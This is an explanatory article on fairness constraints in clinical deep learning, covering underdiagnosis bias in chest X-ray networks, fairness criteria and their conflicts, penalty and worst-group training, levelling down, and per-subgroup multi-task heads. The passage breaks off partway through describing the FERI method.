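# Fairness constraints in deep learning for health: multi-task learning, domain adaptation and causal methods

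## Why clinical neural networks serve some patients worse

Fairness constraints are conditions that developers add to a machine-learning model's training to limit how much its behaviour differs between groups of people. In medicine, these models are mostly deep neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that developers fit to past cases until the output matches the recorded diagnosis. Such networks detect disease in X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans, and use hospital records to estimate risks such as death in intensive care. They often make more errors for some groups of patients than for others. Researchers compare a model's behaviour across sensitive attributes, which are patient characteristics such as sex, age or self-reported race. Patients who share a value of a sensitive attribute form a subgroup. Multi-task learning, domain adaptation and causal inference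 are three families of methods that aim to reduce the differences between subgroups.

The best-known disparity comes from chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 707,626 images of 129,819 patients from three public collections, which were MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The networks could label an image with diseases or with "no finding", and the researchers counted how often patients with a recorded disease were labelled "no finding". On MIMIC-CXR, this happened more often to female patients, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The error tended to be more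 common still in patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the networks missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women. Healthy patients in the same groups received false disease labels less often than others did, which suggests that the networks were biased towards predicting "healthy" for these groups and not just less accurate. The results differed on the NIH images, where disease was missed most often in men and patients over 80, but only 37 "no finding" test images came from patients over 80, and that hospital admits only people whose illness its researchers are studying.

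Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found similar disparities in CheXzero, a newer network that learned from X-rays and the accompanying radiology reports, without disease labels. On MIMIC-CXR, it missed disease more often in women, in Black patients and in patients aged 18 to 40. Its miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. On 666 CheXpert images that three radiologists also read, the network was at least as accurate as the radiologists on three findings, but its miss rates differed more between subgroups than theirs did.

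Researchers dispute what this pattern means. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, pointed out that healthy X-rays are more common among younger patients. In CheXpert, 7% of white women over 40 have the "no finding" label, compared with 15% of those under 40; for Black women, the shares are 9% and 21%. Given such differences, one would expect a single cut-off for all patients to produce unequal error rates. They also questioned the test labels. If doctors underdiagnosed a group in the past, the training and test labels contain the same mistakes. A network that copied those mistakes could then look fair in the test, while one that caught the missed disease would look unfair. Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, likewise argued that researchers must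 account for other differences between groups before they attribute a gap to group membership. Neither comment shows that the networks are fair, and an ill patient whom a network labels healthy is worse off whatever the cause. The remedy does depend on the cause, though, and knowing how such a network reaches a decision helps explain why.

### From image to decision

A clinical network turns its input, such as the grid of brightness values in an X-ray, into a decision in three stages. First, a feature extractor, made of many layers of simple arithmetic, condenses the input into several hundred numbers called the representation. A prediction head then converts the representation into a risk score for each disease, often by taking a weighted sum of the numbers and mapping it to a value between 0 and 1. Finally, the software flags every patient whose score reaches a set threshold.

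To train the network, developers need a loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from the recorded diagnosis. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true answer. For a patient with the disease, a score of 0.8 costs 0.22 and a score of 0.2 costs 1.61. The training software adjusts the numbers in the extractor and the head, step by step, in whatever direction lowers the average loss over all training patients. This is ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The average contains a hidden weighting. If subgroup g supplies n_g of the N training patients and has an average loss of L_g, the total is

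L = Σ_g (n_g / N) · L_g

so each subgroup counts in proportion to its size. In MIMIC-CXR, white patients make up 67.6% of the data with a recorded race and Hispanic patients 6.4%. Suppose an adjustment lowers the average loss for white patients by 0.01, raises it for Hispanic patients by 0.10 and leaves everyone else alone. The total still falls, so ordinary training makes the adjustment. A large network can often fit both subgroups at once, which makes such trades a risk and not a certainty.

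### Measures of error and criteria of fairness

In a hypothetical example, a network scores 65 patients from two subgroups. Each patient receives a score of either 20% or 80%, and the threshold is 50%.

| Subgroup | Score | Patients | With disease | Without disease | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 | yes |
| A | 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 | no |
| B | 80% | 5 | 4 | 1 | yes |
| B | 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 | no |

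The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of patients with the disease whom the network flags, 16 of 20 in subgroup A (80%) and 4 of 8 in subgroup B (50%). The false negative rate is the share of patients with the disease whom it misses, 20% in A and 50% in B. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom it flags, 4 of 20 in A (20%) and 1 of 17 in B (6%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 80% in both subgroups. A score is calibrated when it matches the observed frequency of the disease, so that about 20% of patients with a score of 20% have it.

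The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks patients, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here the AUROC is 0.80 in A, 0.72 in B and 0.79 overall. The overall figure mostly reflects the larger subgroup. The networks in the underdiagnosis study had average AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.86, close to the best of their time, but those averages did not show which patients were being underdiagnosed.

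A fairness criterion requires one or more of these quantities to be equal across subgroups. In *What is Fair?*, Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024) count more than two dozen definitions of fairness, four of which come up very often in clinical work.

Demographic parity holds if the network flags the same share of patients in every subgroup. It fails here because the network flags 50% of patients in A and 20% in B. Medical researchers seldom require it, because diseases differ in frequency between groups. Multiple sclerosis, for example, is more common in women, so a model that flagged men equally often would have to misclassify some patients. Equal opportunity requires one of the two rates, usually the true positive rate, to be equal across subgroups. It also fails here, with true positive rates of 80% and 50%. The underdiagnosis study tested for this kind of equality, since a false "no finding"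 is a missed disease. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so it fails as well.

The scores in the table are calibrated within groups, since a score of 20% means a 20% risk in both A and B. Calibration within groups could easily fail without anyone noticing. If 2 of the 20 low-scoring patients in A and 6 of the 20 in B had the disease, the pooled rate would still be 8 in 40, or 20%, but the score would overstate the risk in A and understate it in B. The original scores pass one criterion and fail three. When a disease is more common in one subgroup, no imperfect network can equalise both error rates and the predictive value across subgroups.

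The distinction between ranking and threshold matters to the chest X-ray dispute. A network may rank one subgroup's images badly, which only a better network can fix, or it may rank them well but score them all somewhat higher, which creates a gap at the shared threshold. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, fitted 117 chest X-ray classifiers on top of nine public feature extractors and compared race groups within each hospital. In MIMIC-CXR, the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 of the classifiers, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding. In CheXpert, it differed significantly in 54, by a median of 6. The AUROC did not differ significantly by race for any classifier at either hospital.

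That result could have missed moderate differences in ranking between race groups, because the smaller groups contain few patients and an AUROC gap in MIMIC-CXR had to exceed roughly 0.08 to be detected. It also does not repeat the underdiagnosis finding for race, since these were false alarms for particular diseases and sensitivity did not differ significantly by race in either hospital. Within hospitals, however, 64 of the 117 classifiers ranked patients significantly less accurately in some age bands than in others.

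The effect of thresholds alone is clearest for rare findings. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) kept a network's scores fixed and changed only the thresholds. On VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese chest X-ray dataset, the false negative rate for rare findings fell from 47% to 27%, and in the worst-served age group from 63% to 13%. However, rare-finding flags rose from about 5 to 39 per 100 examinations. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set held only 56 rare positives. On the much larger MIMIC-CXR, the overall false negative rate fell only from 87% to 74%.

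### Where the differences come from

A network has little to learn from when a subgroup has few examples. This scarcity is the usual first explanation for worse performance, but it does not account for every gap. *CheXclusion* (2020), the forerunner of the underdiagnosis study, reported that 8.98% of the patients in its data were on Medicaid. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a review in which the data for imaging models came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, and 34 US states contributed none. In *One Size Fits None*, however, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested a network that predicts death in intensive care and found a lower AUROC for Black patients (0.86), who made up 9% of the data, than for Asian patients (0.91), who made up 2%.

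Data can also be noisier for some patients. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and the estimate is less reliable in frail people with little muscle. Roller and colleagues suggest this as one reason their model of transplant failure did worse for older patients.

Differences in prevalence change error rates at a shared threshold, as with the young women in CheXpert, and they also distort some performance measures. In the intensive-care study, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the proportion of flags that are correct as the threshold moves, was 0.61 overall and 0.45 for Black patients. Part of that gap arises because this measure tends to fall when the outcome is rarer, and 9% of Black patients died, compared with 13% of all patients.

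Disease may also look different in different groups of patients. Younger women tend to have denser breast tissue, which makes tumours harder to see, and Gao and colleagues cite a mammogram-reading system with lower sensitivity for women aged 40 to 49 than for older women.

Biased labels are the hardest source of disparity to detect because they distort the evaluation as well as the model. TechTarget reports that at hospitals in Michigan and Boston, white patients received medical tests at a 4.5% higher rate than Black patients matched for sex, age, complaint and triage score. Patients who are not tested may be recorded as healthy. A label can also be a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure. One commercial program used the cost of care to measure need and passed over Black patients. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) provides some evidence against label bias. Eight radiologists read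 the X-rays of 500 patients, and their disagreements did not fall disproportionately on any subgroup. However, disagreement measures random noise and would not reveal a mistake that all eight shared.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute does not help

Withholding the sensitive attribute from a network does not necessarily prevent these disparities. The networks in the underdiagnosis study received only images, never the patient's sex, age, race or insurance, and still served some patients worse. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Progress and Prospects for Fairness in Healthcare and Medical Image Analysis*, trace such failures to other inputs that are related to the attribute. A medical image is itself such an input.

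In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict only self-reported race. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images, the AUROC for identifying Black patients was between 0.96 and 0.98. It was 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The researchers then tested what might explain these results. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, the list of diagnoses at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together 0.65. Even when they filtered the X-rays until the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize them as X-rays, the networks could still predict race. A ninth of the image was usually enough. The researchers found no single region or feature that a developer could mask to prevent the prediction.

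Three radiologists whom Yang and colleagues asked to judge race from X-rays did barely better than chance. Yet a simple classifier trained on CheXzero's representation identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78 and women with 0.92, although CheXzero itself was not trained on demographics. How well networks predict demographics varies with the type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that, in heart ultrasound, networks predicted age and sex well but predicted race poorly, apparently from other characteristics that differ between the groups.

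The experiments establish that removing the race column from a table leaves information about race in the remaining data. Removing the column also prevents the hospital from computing error rates by race. The experiments don't prove that a diagnostic network uses race when it diagnoses. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models appear to do so, but their experiments measured how well models recognize race, not how they diagnose. Researchers need separate methods, such as shortcut testing, to find out whether a network relies on what it encodes.

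### Before, during and after training

Xu and colleagues group the remedies by when developers apply them. Before training, developers can gather more data, give small subgroups more weight, or correct the labels. During training, they can change the loss function or the network's structure. After training, they can adjust the network's scores or thresholds for each subgroup without retraining it.

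The right stage at which to correct a disparity depends on its source. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that reweighting or new thresholds can correct for differences in prevalence, but that mistaken labels must be replaced. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that setting thresholds by subgroup also has practical limits. The hospital must know each patient's subgroup, small subgroups give unreliable thresholds, and the number of thresholds multiplies with each added attribute.

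In multi-task learning, a single network learns several prediction tasks from a shared representation during training. There might be one task per subgroup, or the network might predict both the disease and the sensitive attribute. Domain adaptation, also applied mainly during training, treats subgroups as separate data sources and trains the network to represent them similarly. Causal inference can be used at any stage, because researchers start by drawing a diagram of which variables they assume influence which, then use it to decide which differences between subgroups a remedy should remove and which reflect real differences in disease.

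## What a fairness constraint demands and what it costs

Methods that reduce disparities during training have to settle how much accuracy to give up for a smaller difference between subgroups. A fairness constraint makes that trade explicit. Let L(θ) be the average loss of a network whose adjustable numbers are θ, and let G(θ) be a fairness gap, such as the difference in false negative rate between women and men. The constrained problem is

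minimise L(θ) subject to G(θ) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap the developers will accept. An ε of 0 demands strict equality. Standard training software lowers a single quantity step by step and has no way to enforce a separate limit, so developers usually add the gap to the loss as a penalty:

minimise L(θ) + λ · G(θ)

The number λ sets how much the loss may rise in exchange for a smaller gap. At λ = 0, this is ordinary training. At λ = 2, a 0.01 reduction in the gap justifies a rise of up to 0.02 in the loss. Developers who use a penalty choose λ and then measure the gap that results, whereas a constraint lets them choose the gap directly and then measure how much the loss rises.

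The software uses only data from the training patients to enforce the constraint. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that a large network can fit those patients almost without error. The gap in error between groups is then close to zero in training, even if it is large for new patients, so the real gap has to be measured on patients held back from training.

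### Smooth substitutes for error rates

Error rates are also hard to use directly in training, which adjusts each number in the network according to the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change if that number moved slightly. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an ill patient's score rises from 0.41 to 0.42. The network still misses the patient, so the false negative rate stays the same and its slope is zero. If the score passes 0.5, the rate jumps and has no slope at that point. A penalty built from real error rates would therefore almost never provide a direction for adjusting the network.

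Developers replace the rate with a quantity that changes smoothly, most simply the average score of the ill patients in each subgroup. Equal averages don't guarantee equal rates, however. Two ill patients who both score 0.45 have the same average as two who score 0.10 and 0.80, but at a threshold of 0.5 the network misses both in the first pair and only one in the second. Matching the whole distribution of scores is stricter, because it equalises the rates at every threshold.

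*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) describes a substitute based on the worst-served subgroup. The software processes images in batches of 64. Among the diseased images in each batch, it finds the subgroup with the lowest average predicted probability of disease, whose disease the network is most likely to miss. It searches all age bands, races and sexes together, so it might pick women in one batch and Black patients in the next. Ideally, even the lowest-scoring diseased image in that subgroup would score above the highest-scoring healthy image in the batch.

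A minimum or maximum depends on a single image, so the researchers use smooth versions of both. They apply them to logits, which are the scores before the network squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1:

smooth max = log Σ exp(x_i)

smooth min = −log Σ exp(−x_i)

margin = smooth max (all healthy images) − smooth min (diseased images in the worst-served subgroup)

Suppose the healthy images have logits of −2 and 0, and the subgroup's diseased images have logits of −0.5 and 1. The smooth maximum is 0.13 and the smooth minimum is −0.70, which gives a margin of 0.83. A positive margin means the two sets are too close or overlap, and the software adds it to the loss, multiplied by a weight of 0.5 or 0.6 depending on the dataset. A negative margin adds nothing. About 82% of the upward push on the diseased images goes to the one at −0.5, so the network learns from both images, not only the lower-scoring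 one. A second, symmetric term pushes down the scores of healthy images in the subgroup where they are highest. Neither term rewards the network for doing worse on a better-served subgroup.

The researchers tested the method on 3,300 maps of the retina's nerve layer, about half of them from patients with glaucoma, and on 82,282 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They measured disparity by dividing the lowest subgroup true positive rate by the highest, doing the same for false positive rates, and subtracting the average of the two ratios from 1, so that 0 means equalized odds. Averaged over age, race and sex, disparity fell from 0.354 to 0.226 on the retinal maps and from 0.254 to 0.127 on the X-rays. The AUROC fell by only 0.006 on the retinal maps, from 0.845, and by 0.007 on the X-rays, from 0.749. Either term alone reduced the disparity on the retinal maps to about 0.25.

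A ratio can make a small difference look large. With equal true positive rates, false positive rates of 2% and 4% give a disparity of 0.25, while 20% and 22% give 0.05. A ratio can also improve because the model got worse for the better-served subgroup. Kurian and colleagues write that their method does not help one subgroup by harming another, but they do not publish the subgroup error rates needed to check this.

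### Why the criteria conflict

Even with a perfect substitute, developers would still have to decide which quantity to equalise, and they can't equalise them all. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients, and 10% of one and 30% of the other have a disease. A network with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups satisfies equalized odds exactly.

| | 10% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
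|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Share of all patients flagged | 17% | 31% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 77% |

A positive result is more likely to be wrong than right in the low-prevalence group, but it is right about 77% of the time in the high-prevalence group. Demographic parity also fails, because the network flags a different proportion of each group. To reach 77% in the low-prevalence group at the same sensitivity, the network would need a false positive rate of 2.6% there, which would violate equalized odds.

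The general result follows from Bayes' rule. For prevalence p, true positive rate TPR, false positive rate FPR and positive predictive value PPV,

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] · [TPR / FPR]

If two groups have the same error rates, the last factor is the same for both, so their predictive values can match only if their prevalences do. A network with no false positives is an exception, because everyone it flags is ill. But if it misses some ill patients, the patients it clears will still be ill more often in the high-prevalence group. A network can therefore have equal error rates and equal positive and negative predictive values across the two groups only if they have the same prevalence or the network makes no mistakes.

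Risk scores run into the same conflict before anyone sets a threshold. If scores are calibrated within a group, their average equals the prevalence. Write m₁ for the average score of ill patients and m₀ for that of healthy patients. Then

p = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀, so m₀ / (1 − m₁) = p / (1 − p)

If ill patients have the same average score in both groups, and healthy patients do too, the left side is the same for both groups, so their prevalences must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0. Reviews such as *AI-driven healthcare* call such a result the impossibility theorem. It rules out exact equality, but the conflict in practice shrinks as the prevalences get closer. With prevalences of 10% and 12%, the network in the example would have predictive values of 47% and 52%. Larger differences in prevalence are common in medicine, and researchers have measured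 the resulting conflict between reducing error-rate gaps and maintaining calibration in chest X-ray models.

Developers must therefore choose a criterion for each clinical task. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) argue in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* that when a serious condition needs immediate treatment, extra false alarms are easier to accept than extra missed cases, which favours equal opportunity (equal true positive rates across groups). Gao and colleagues describe how researchers chose equalized odds for a COVID-19 screening tool in emergency departments, because missed infections would leave some groups poorly monitored and false alarms would subject others to needless tests. Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* that narrowing the gap between groups on the chosen criterion may lower sensitivity,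 add false alerts or worsen calibration.

### What penalties did to hospital prediction models

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, measured these side effects using records of 198,644 patients from Stanford's hospitals, insurance claims covering 8.1 million patients, and records of 26,170 intensive-care patients from Boston. Their networks predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay, or readmission within 30 days. The sensitive attributes were race and ethnicity, sex, and age, where the data allowed, giving 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute.

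For each combination, the researchers trained networks with six penalties, two for each of three criteria: demographic parity, equalized odds, and equal opportunity for patients who had the outcome. One version of each penalty compared average scores between a subgroup and the whole population, and the other compared the full distributions of scores. The researchers tried ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10 and tracked both the gap and performance within every subgroup.

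Without a penalty, the Stanford readmission model had an AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. It was well calibrated, with average errors below one percentage point in every racial group. Penalties for equalized odds or equal opportunity usually narrowed the targeted gap. But with few exceptions, ranking accuracy fell in every subgroup as the penalty weight λ rose, including those the penalty was meant to help. Calibration within subgroups also generally worsened.

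Demographic parity penalties had more varied effects. Some changed performance very little, and one raised the readmission model's AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. This is odd for a criterion that medical researchers seldom want, and it suggests that a penalty can occasionally help for reasons unrelated to its criterion. Penalties could also fail to narrow the gap they targeted. Penalising differences by sex in the readmission model's scores for readmitted patients left a larger gap at the strongest penalty (0.0069) than with no penalty (0.0056).

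These harms may be somewhat overstated. Pfohl and colleagues note that a true constraint might achieve the same equality with less damage than a penalty, although constrained training is typically guaranteed to satisfy the limit only for models simpler than deep networks. The study also doesn't show that penalties must harm everyone. But a network that gives all patients nearly the same score is useless and still satisfies all three criteria, and penalizing the gap does not by itself steer training away from that outcome.

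### Levelling down and the case against strict parity

Levelling down means closing a gap between subgroups by making the model worse for the better-served one without helping the other. It happens because a constraint that requires equal performance does not specify how good that performance must be. A sensitivity of 50% in both subgroups satisfies it just as 90% in both does. Developers usually look for the most accurate network that satisfies the constraint, but that network can still harm patients.

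The hypothetical network with subgroups A and B illustrates this. Suppose it has ten times as many patients as before. In A, it flags 200 patients with a score of 80% and clears 200 with a score of 20%. In B, it flags 50 and clears 200 with the same scores. Its sensitivity is 80% in A and 50% in B. There are two simple ways to equalise it:

- **Raise B to 80%.** The network flags 120 more patients in B who have a score of 20%. It finds 24 more ill patients and adds 96 false alarms, which makes 72 more errors overall.
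- **Lower A to 50%.** The network stops flagging 75 patients in A who have a score of 80%. It misses 60 more ill patients and avoids 15 false alarms, which makes 45 more errors overall.

A search for accuracy picks the second option. Sixty more ill patients go undetected, and nobody in B benefits.

Fairness methods often move both subgroups towards each other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard census and credit data. The toolkits raised the chosen rate for the worse-off sex and lowered it for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite an analysis of image-recognition methods, most of which improved equal opportunity by lowering average sensitivity in every group. The published gap is a single number, so it doesn't show who gained or lost.

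Their argument against strict parity starts from an imagined lung-cancer screening tool that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The developers first raise sensitivity for Black patients as far as they can without an unacceptable number of false alarms. A gap remains, and they can close it only by missing more cancers in white patients. The case against doing so has five premises:

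1. Diagnostic performance is valuable in itself, because lower sensitivity means more untreated cancers.
2. Missing more cancers in white patients does nothing for Black patients, whose sensitivity is already as high as the developers can make it.
3. A change that harms some people and directly helps nobody needs a justification. Either equality is worth having whatever its effects, or the change has indirect benefits.
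4. Few people value equality above everything else. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are.
5. Indirect benefits are rare in this setting. Colleges may need to cut some men's sports funding to pay for women's teams, but a correct diagnosis for one patient does not use up a diagnosis that another could have had.

So developers should not level down to reach parity. The fifth premise has exceptions. A county in Oregon once suspended all marriage licences to press the state to let same-sex couples marry, and a developer could similarly degrade a model to stop a hospital from using it before it works for everyone. That would be a deliberate protest, whereas a toolkit levels down without anyone deciding that it should.

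Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, defend strict equality of prediction errors. They hold that any unequal distribution needs a justification everyone could accept. People may need or deserve different amounts of a resource, such as treatment, but in their view nobody needs or deserves a higher chance of a wrong prediction. They therefore find no adequate justification for unequal errors, and would require equality even between groups defined by education. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that this ignores the harm to patients whose cancers the tool would newly miss. Their reply seems right about levelling down, where the only way to remove an inequality is to harm patients without benefiting anyone, because that harm is a reason to tolerate the inequality.

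The demand for justification is stronger against the second premise, because developers may decide too early that they have done all they can for the worse-served group. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* agrees that levelling down is particularly questionable in medicine, and matches other remedies to the cause of the gap, such as more accurate labels, additional measurements or a more flexible model. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* adds that better average outcomes are not enough if the people left worse off come mainly from already disadvantaged groups. One can accept both points and still reject strict parity. *The ideal of equal health revisited* argues this for health in general, holding that equality is often good but levelling down never is.

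In *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025) question whether unequal accuracy is wrong in itself. In their hypothetical case, trained graders detect 90% of serious diabetic eye disease, while an algorithm detects 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. Despite the gap, every group does better than before, and people who think justice requires only good enough care for everyone would see nothing unjust in it. If the algorithm detected only 89% in that ethnic group, it would fall below the existing standard of care, and they argue that using it on everyone would then be objectionable under every reasonable theory of justice. The gap also widens from 3 to 11 percentage points, but their judgment depends on whether care for the worse-served group falls below an acceptable level.

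### Protecting the worst-served subgroup

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose training models with a minimum rate constraint, such as a sensitivity of at least 85% in every subgroup. Making performance worse for the better-served subgroup never helps to meet this constraint. In a demonstration on census data, they raised the rate of positive decisions for women to that of men without changing the decisions for men, but this reduced overall accuracy more than ordinary parity methods did. The additional errors are false positives, so a hospital that sets a minimum sensitivity also needs the staff and equipment to follow up more patients.

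Worst-group training, also known as group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), pursues a similar aim without a fixed floor. It replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever subgroup currently fares worst:

minimise the largest L_g(θ) over all subgroups g

As training proceeds, the software keeps checking each subgroup's loss and shifts weight towards the subgroup with the highest. The following hypothetical networks show how this differs from the other aims, if subgroup A supplies 80% of the patients:

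| Network | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Y | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Z | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training selects X. Training with a strong penalty on the gap selects Y, which is no better for B than X and much worse for A. Worst-group training selects Z, which is the best of the three for B. Z is slightly worse for A than X is, but this isn't levelling down because B benefits.

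Worst-group training can keep concentrating on one subgroup with little benefit. If that subgroup's disease is harder to see or its labels are noisier, its loss may stay highest whatever the network does. The other subgroups can then get worse, as long as their losses stay below that maximum. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in error rates at the threshold. In tests by Kurian and colleagues, group DRO reduced their measure of disparity from 0.354 to 0.323 on the eye maps and from 0.254 to 0.163 on the X-rays. Their own penalty reduced it more in both cases. Researchers have also tested group DRO on hospital records.

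Hoche and colleagues say developers should decide before picking a method whether to aim for a smaller gap between subgroups or a better result for the worst-served one, and they treat this as an ethical decision. They favour helping the worst-served subgroup when it is large or when errors put its members at serious risk. When the subgroup is very small, they suggest that a correction that lowers accuracy for everyone else may do more harm than good, and that developers should then document the problem so that hospitals can restrict the model's use. Restricting use protects patients from bad predictions but also denies them any benefit the model offers.

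### Thresholds tied to clinical benefit

Error rates count mistakes, but the same mistake can matter a great deal in one disease and little in another. After a possible exposure to rabies, doctors treat the patient even if a test is negative, because a missed case is so dangerous. In breast screening, false alarms can lead to unnecessary surgery. A threshold can take these differences into account directly. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the harm of treating one who does not. Treating a patient with risk r does more good than harm if

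r · B > (1 − r) · H, which means r > H / (B + H)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. If they are equal, it is 50%.

This changes which way of equalising subgroups A and B is better. Judged by accuracy, which counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, levelling down seemed better because it added 45 errors, while raising sensitivity in B added 72. If finding an ill patient is worth nine times the harm of a false alarm, levelling down loses 60 × 9 − 15 = 525 units of benefit, while raising sensitivity in B gains 24 × 9 − 96 = 120 units.

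Raising B alone also creates a problem, because patients in A with a score of 20% face the same risk as patients in B with that score and would benefit just as much from follow-up. The hospital should flag all of them if the right threshold is 10% and none of them if it is 50%, in which case flagging 120 patients in B would do more harm than good. When scores are calibrated in both subgroups and treatment has the same effects in both, one threshold gives every patient the decision with the better expected outcome. Error rates may still differ, because one subgroup may contain more patients whose risk is close to the threshold.

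A shared threshold can be unfair if the score understates risk in one subgroup, because patients there will miss out on treatment they should have had. Calibrating the score to biased labels does not prevent this, since the score may match the recorded diagnoses and still understate the true disease. Benefits and harms can also differ between patients. A frail patient, for example, may face more danger from an invasive follow-up test, which would justify a higher threshold on clinical grounds. When a hospital has too few appointments for everyone above the threshold, it also needs a rule for who goes first, and a risk score alone cannot provide one. For this reason, *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2022) separates the fairness of a prediction from the justice of the rule that allocates resources. *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* similarly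 objects to treating a prediction as if it fixed the decision. A developer who equalises error rates without knowing how doctors will act on a flag therefore cannot tell whether patients will be better off.

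## Multi-task learning with one task per patient group

Penalties and worst-group training change what a network minimises but leave its structure alone. Multi-task learning can change the structure too, by giving each subgroup a small part of the network to itself. In the usual design, known as hard parameter sharing, one feature extractor f, which papers on the subject call the encoder, serves every patient, and each subgroup g has its own prediction head h_g. For a patient with data x,

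score = h_g(f(x))

Developers treat prediction for each subgroup as its own task and minimise a weighted sum of the losses:

L = Σ_g w_g · L_g

If the tasks are predictions for women and for men, the encoder learns from all patients' records, while each head learns only from the records of its own group.

Giving each patient group its own head on a shared encoder is a compromise between a single pooled model, with one head for everybody, and separate models, which share nothing (researchers have also tried these on hospital records). Suppose the encoder has a million parameters and outputs a representation of 300 numbers. Training a separate network for a subgroup of 500 patients would mean fitting a million parameters to those patients' data. With a shared encoder, developers fit only the head's roughly 300 parameters to that subgroup alone. The subgroup still gets its own rule for making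 predictions from the representation. A head for frail patients, for example, could give less weight to creatinine, which reflects their kidney function less reliably.

Sharing can also harm a subgroup when two tasks require opposite changes to the encoder. Suppose raising one shared number slightly would increase the loss in subgroup A at a rate of 0.2 and reduce the loss in subgroup B at a rate of 0.3. With equal weights, the slope of the combined loss is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05, so the software raises the number, and predictions for A get worse. If A supplies 90% of the patients and the weights follow size, the slope is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the software lowers the number, and predictions for B get worse. Ding, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, describe this "negative transfer" as a primary challenge for networks with shared encoders. A small subgroup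 therefore gains most from sharing when its disease shows up in similar features to everyone else's. Otherwise, the outcome depends heavily on the weights w_g.

A separate head also does not correct bad labels, because it learns them just as a shared head would. Hoche and colleagues worked with a model that detected only 48% of events in neurological patients, its worst-served group. Training submodels for the patient groups did not help these patients. The researchers suspected that the problem was the definition of an event, which relied on an arterial pressure threshold, and raised that threshold by 10 mmHg for neurological patients. Their detection rate rose to 63%, with a small loss for respiratory patients.

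### FERI: balancing the pace of learning

In *FERI*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to set the weights automatically during training. They used US records of 160,360 liver transplant patients from 1987 to 2018 to predict whether the transplanted liver, or graft, would fail. The network used 117 facts about the recipient and donor and had one head per subgroup. They trained it separately for sex (two heads), age group (two) and race or ethnicity (four).

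FERI tries to make the loss fall at the same pace in every subgroup. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Each subgroup has a number w_g, which starts at 0. The software converts these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function: z_g = exp(w_g) / Σ exp(w_j).
2. It adjusts the network in the direction that lowers Σ z_g · log L_g. Because of the logarithm, a fall in loss from 0.60 to 0.54 counts the same as a fall from 0.30 to 0.27.
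3. It computes the losses again and records each subgroup's progress, r_g = log L_g (before) − log L_g (after).
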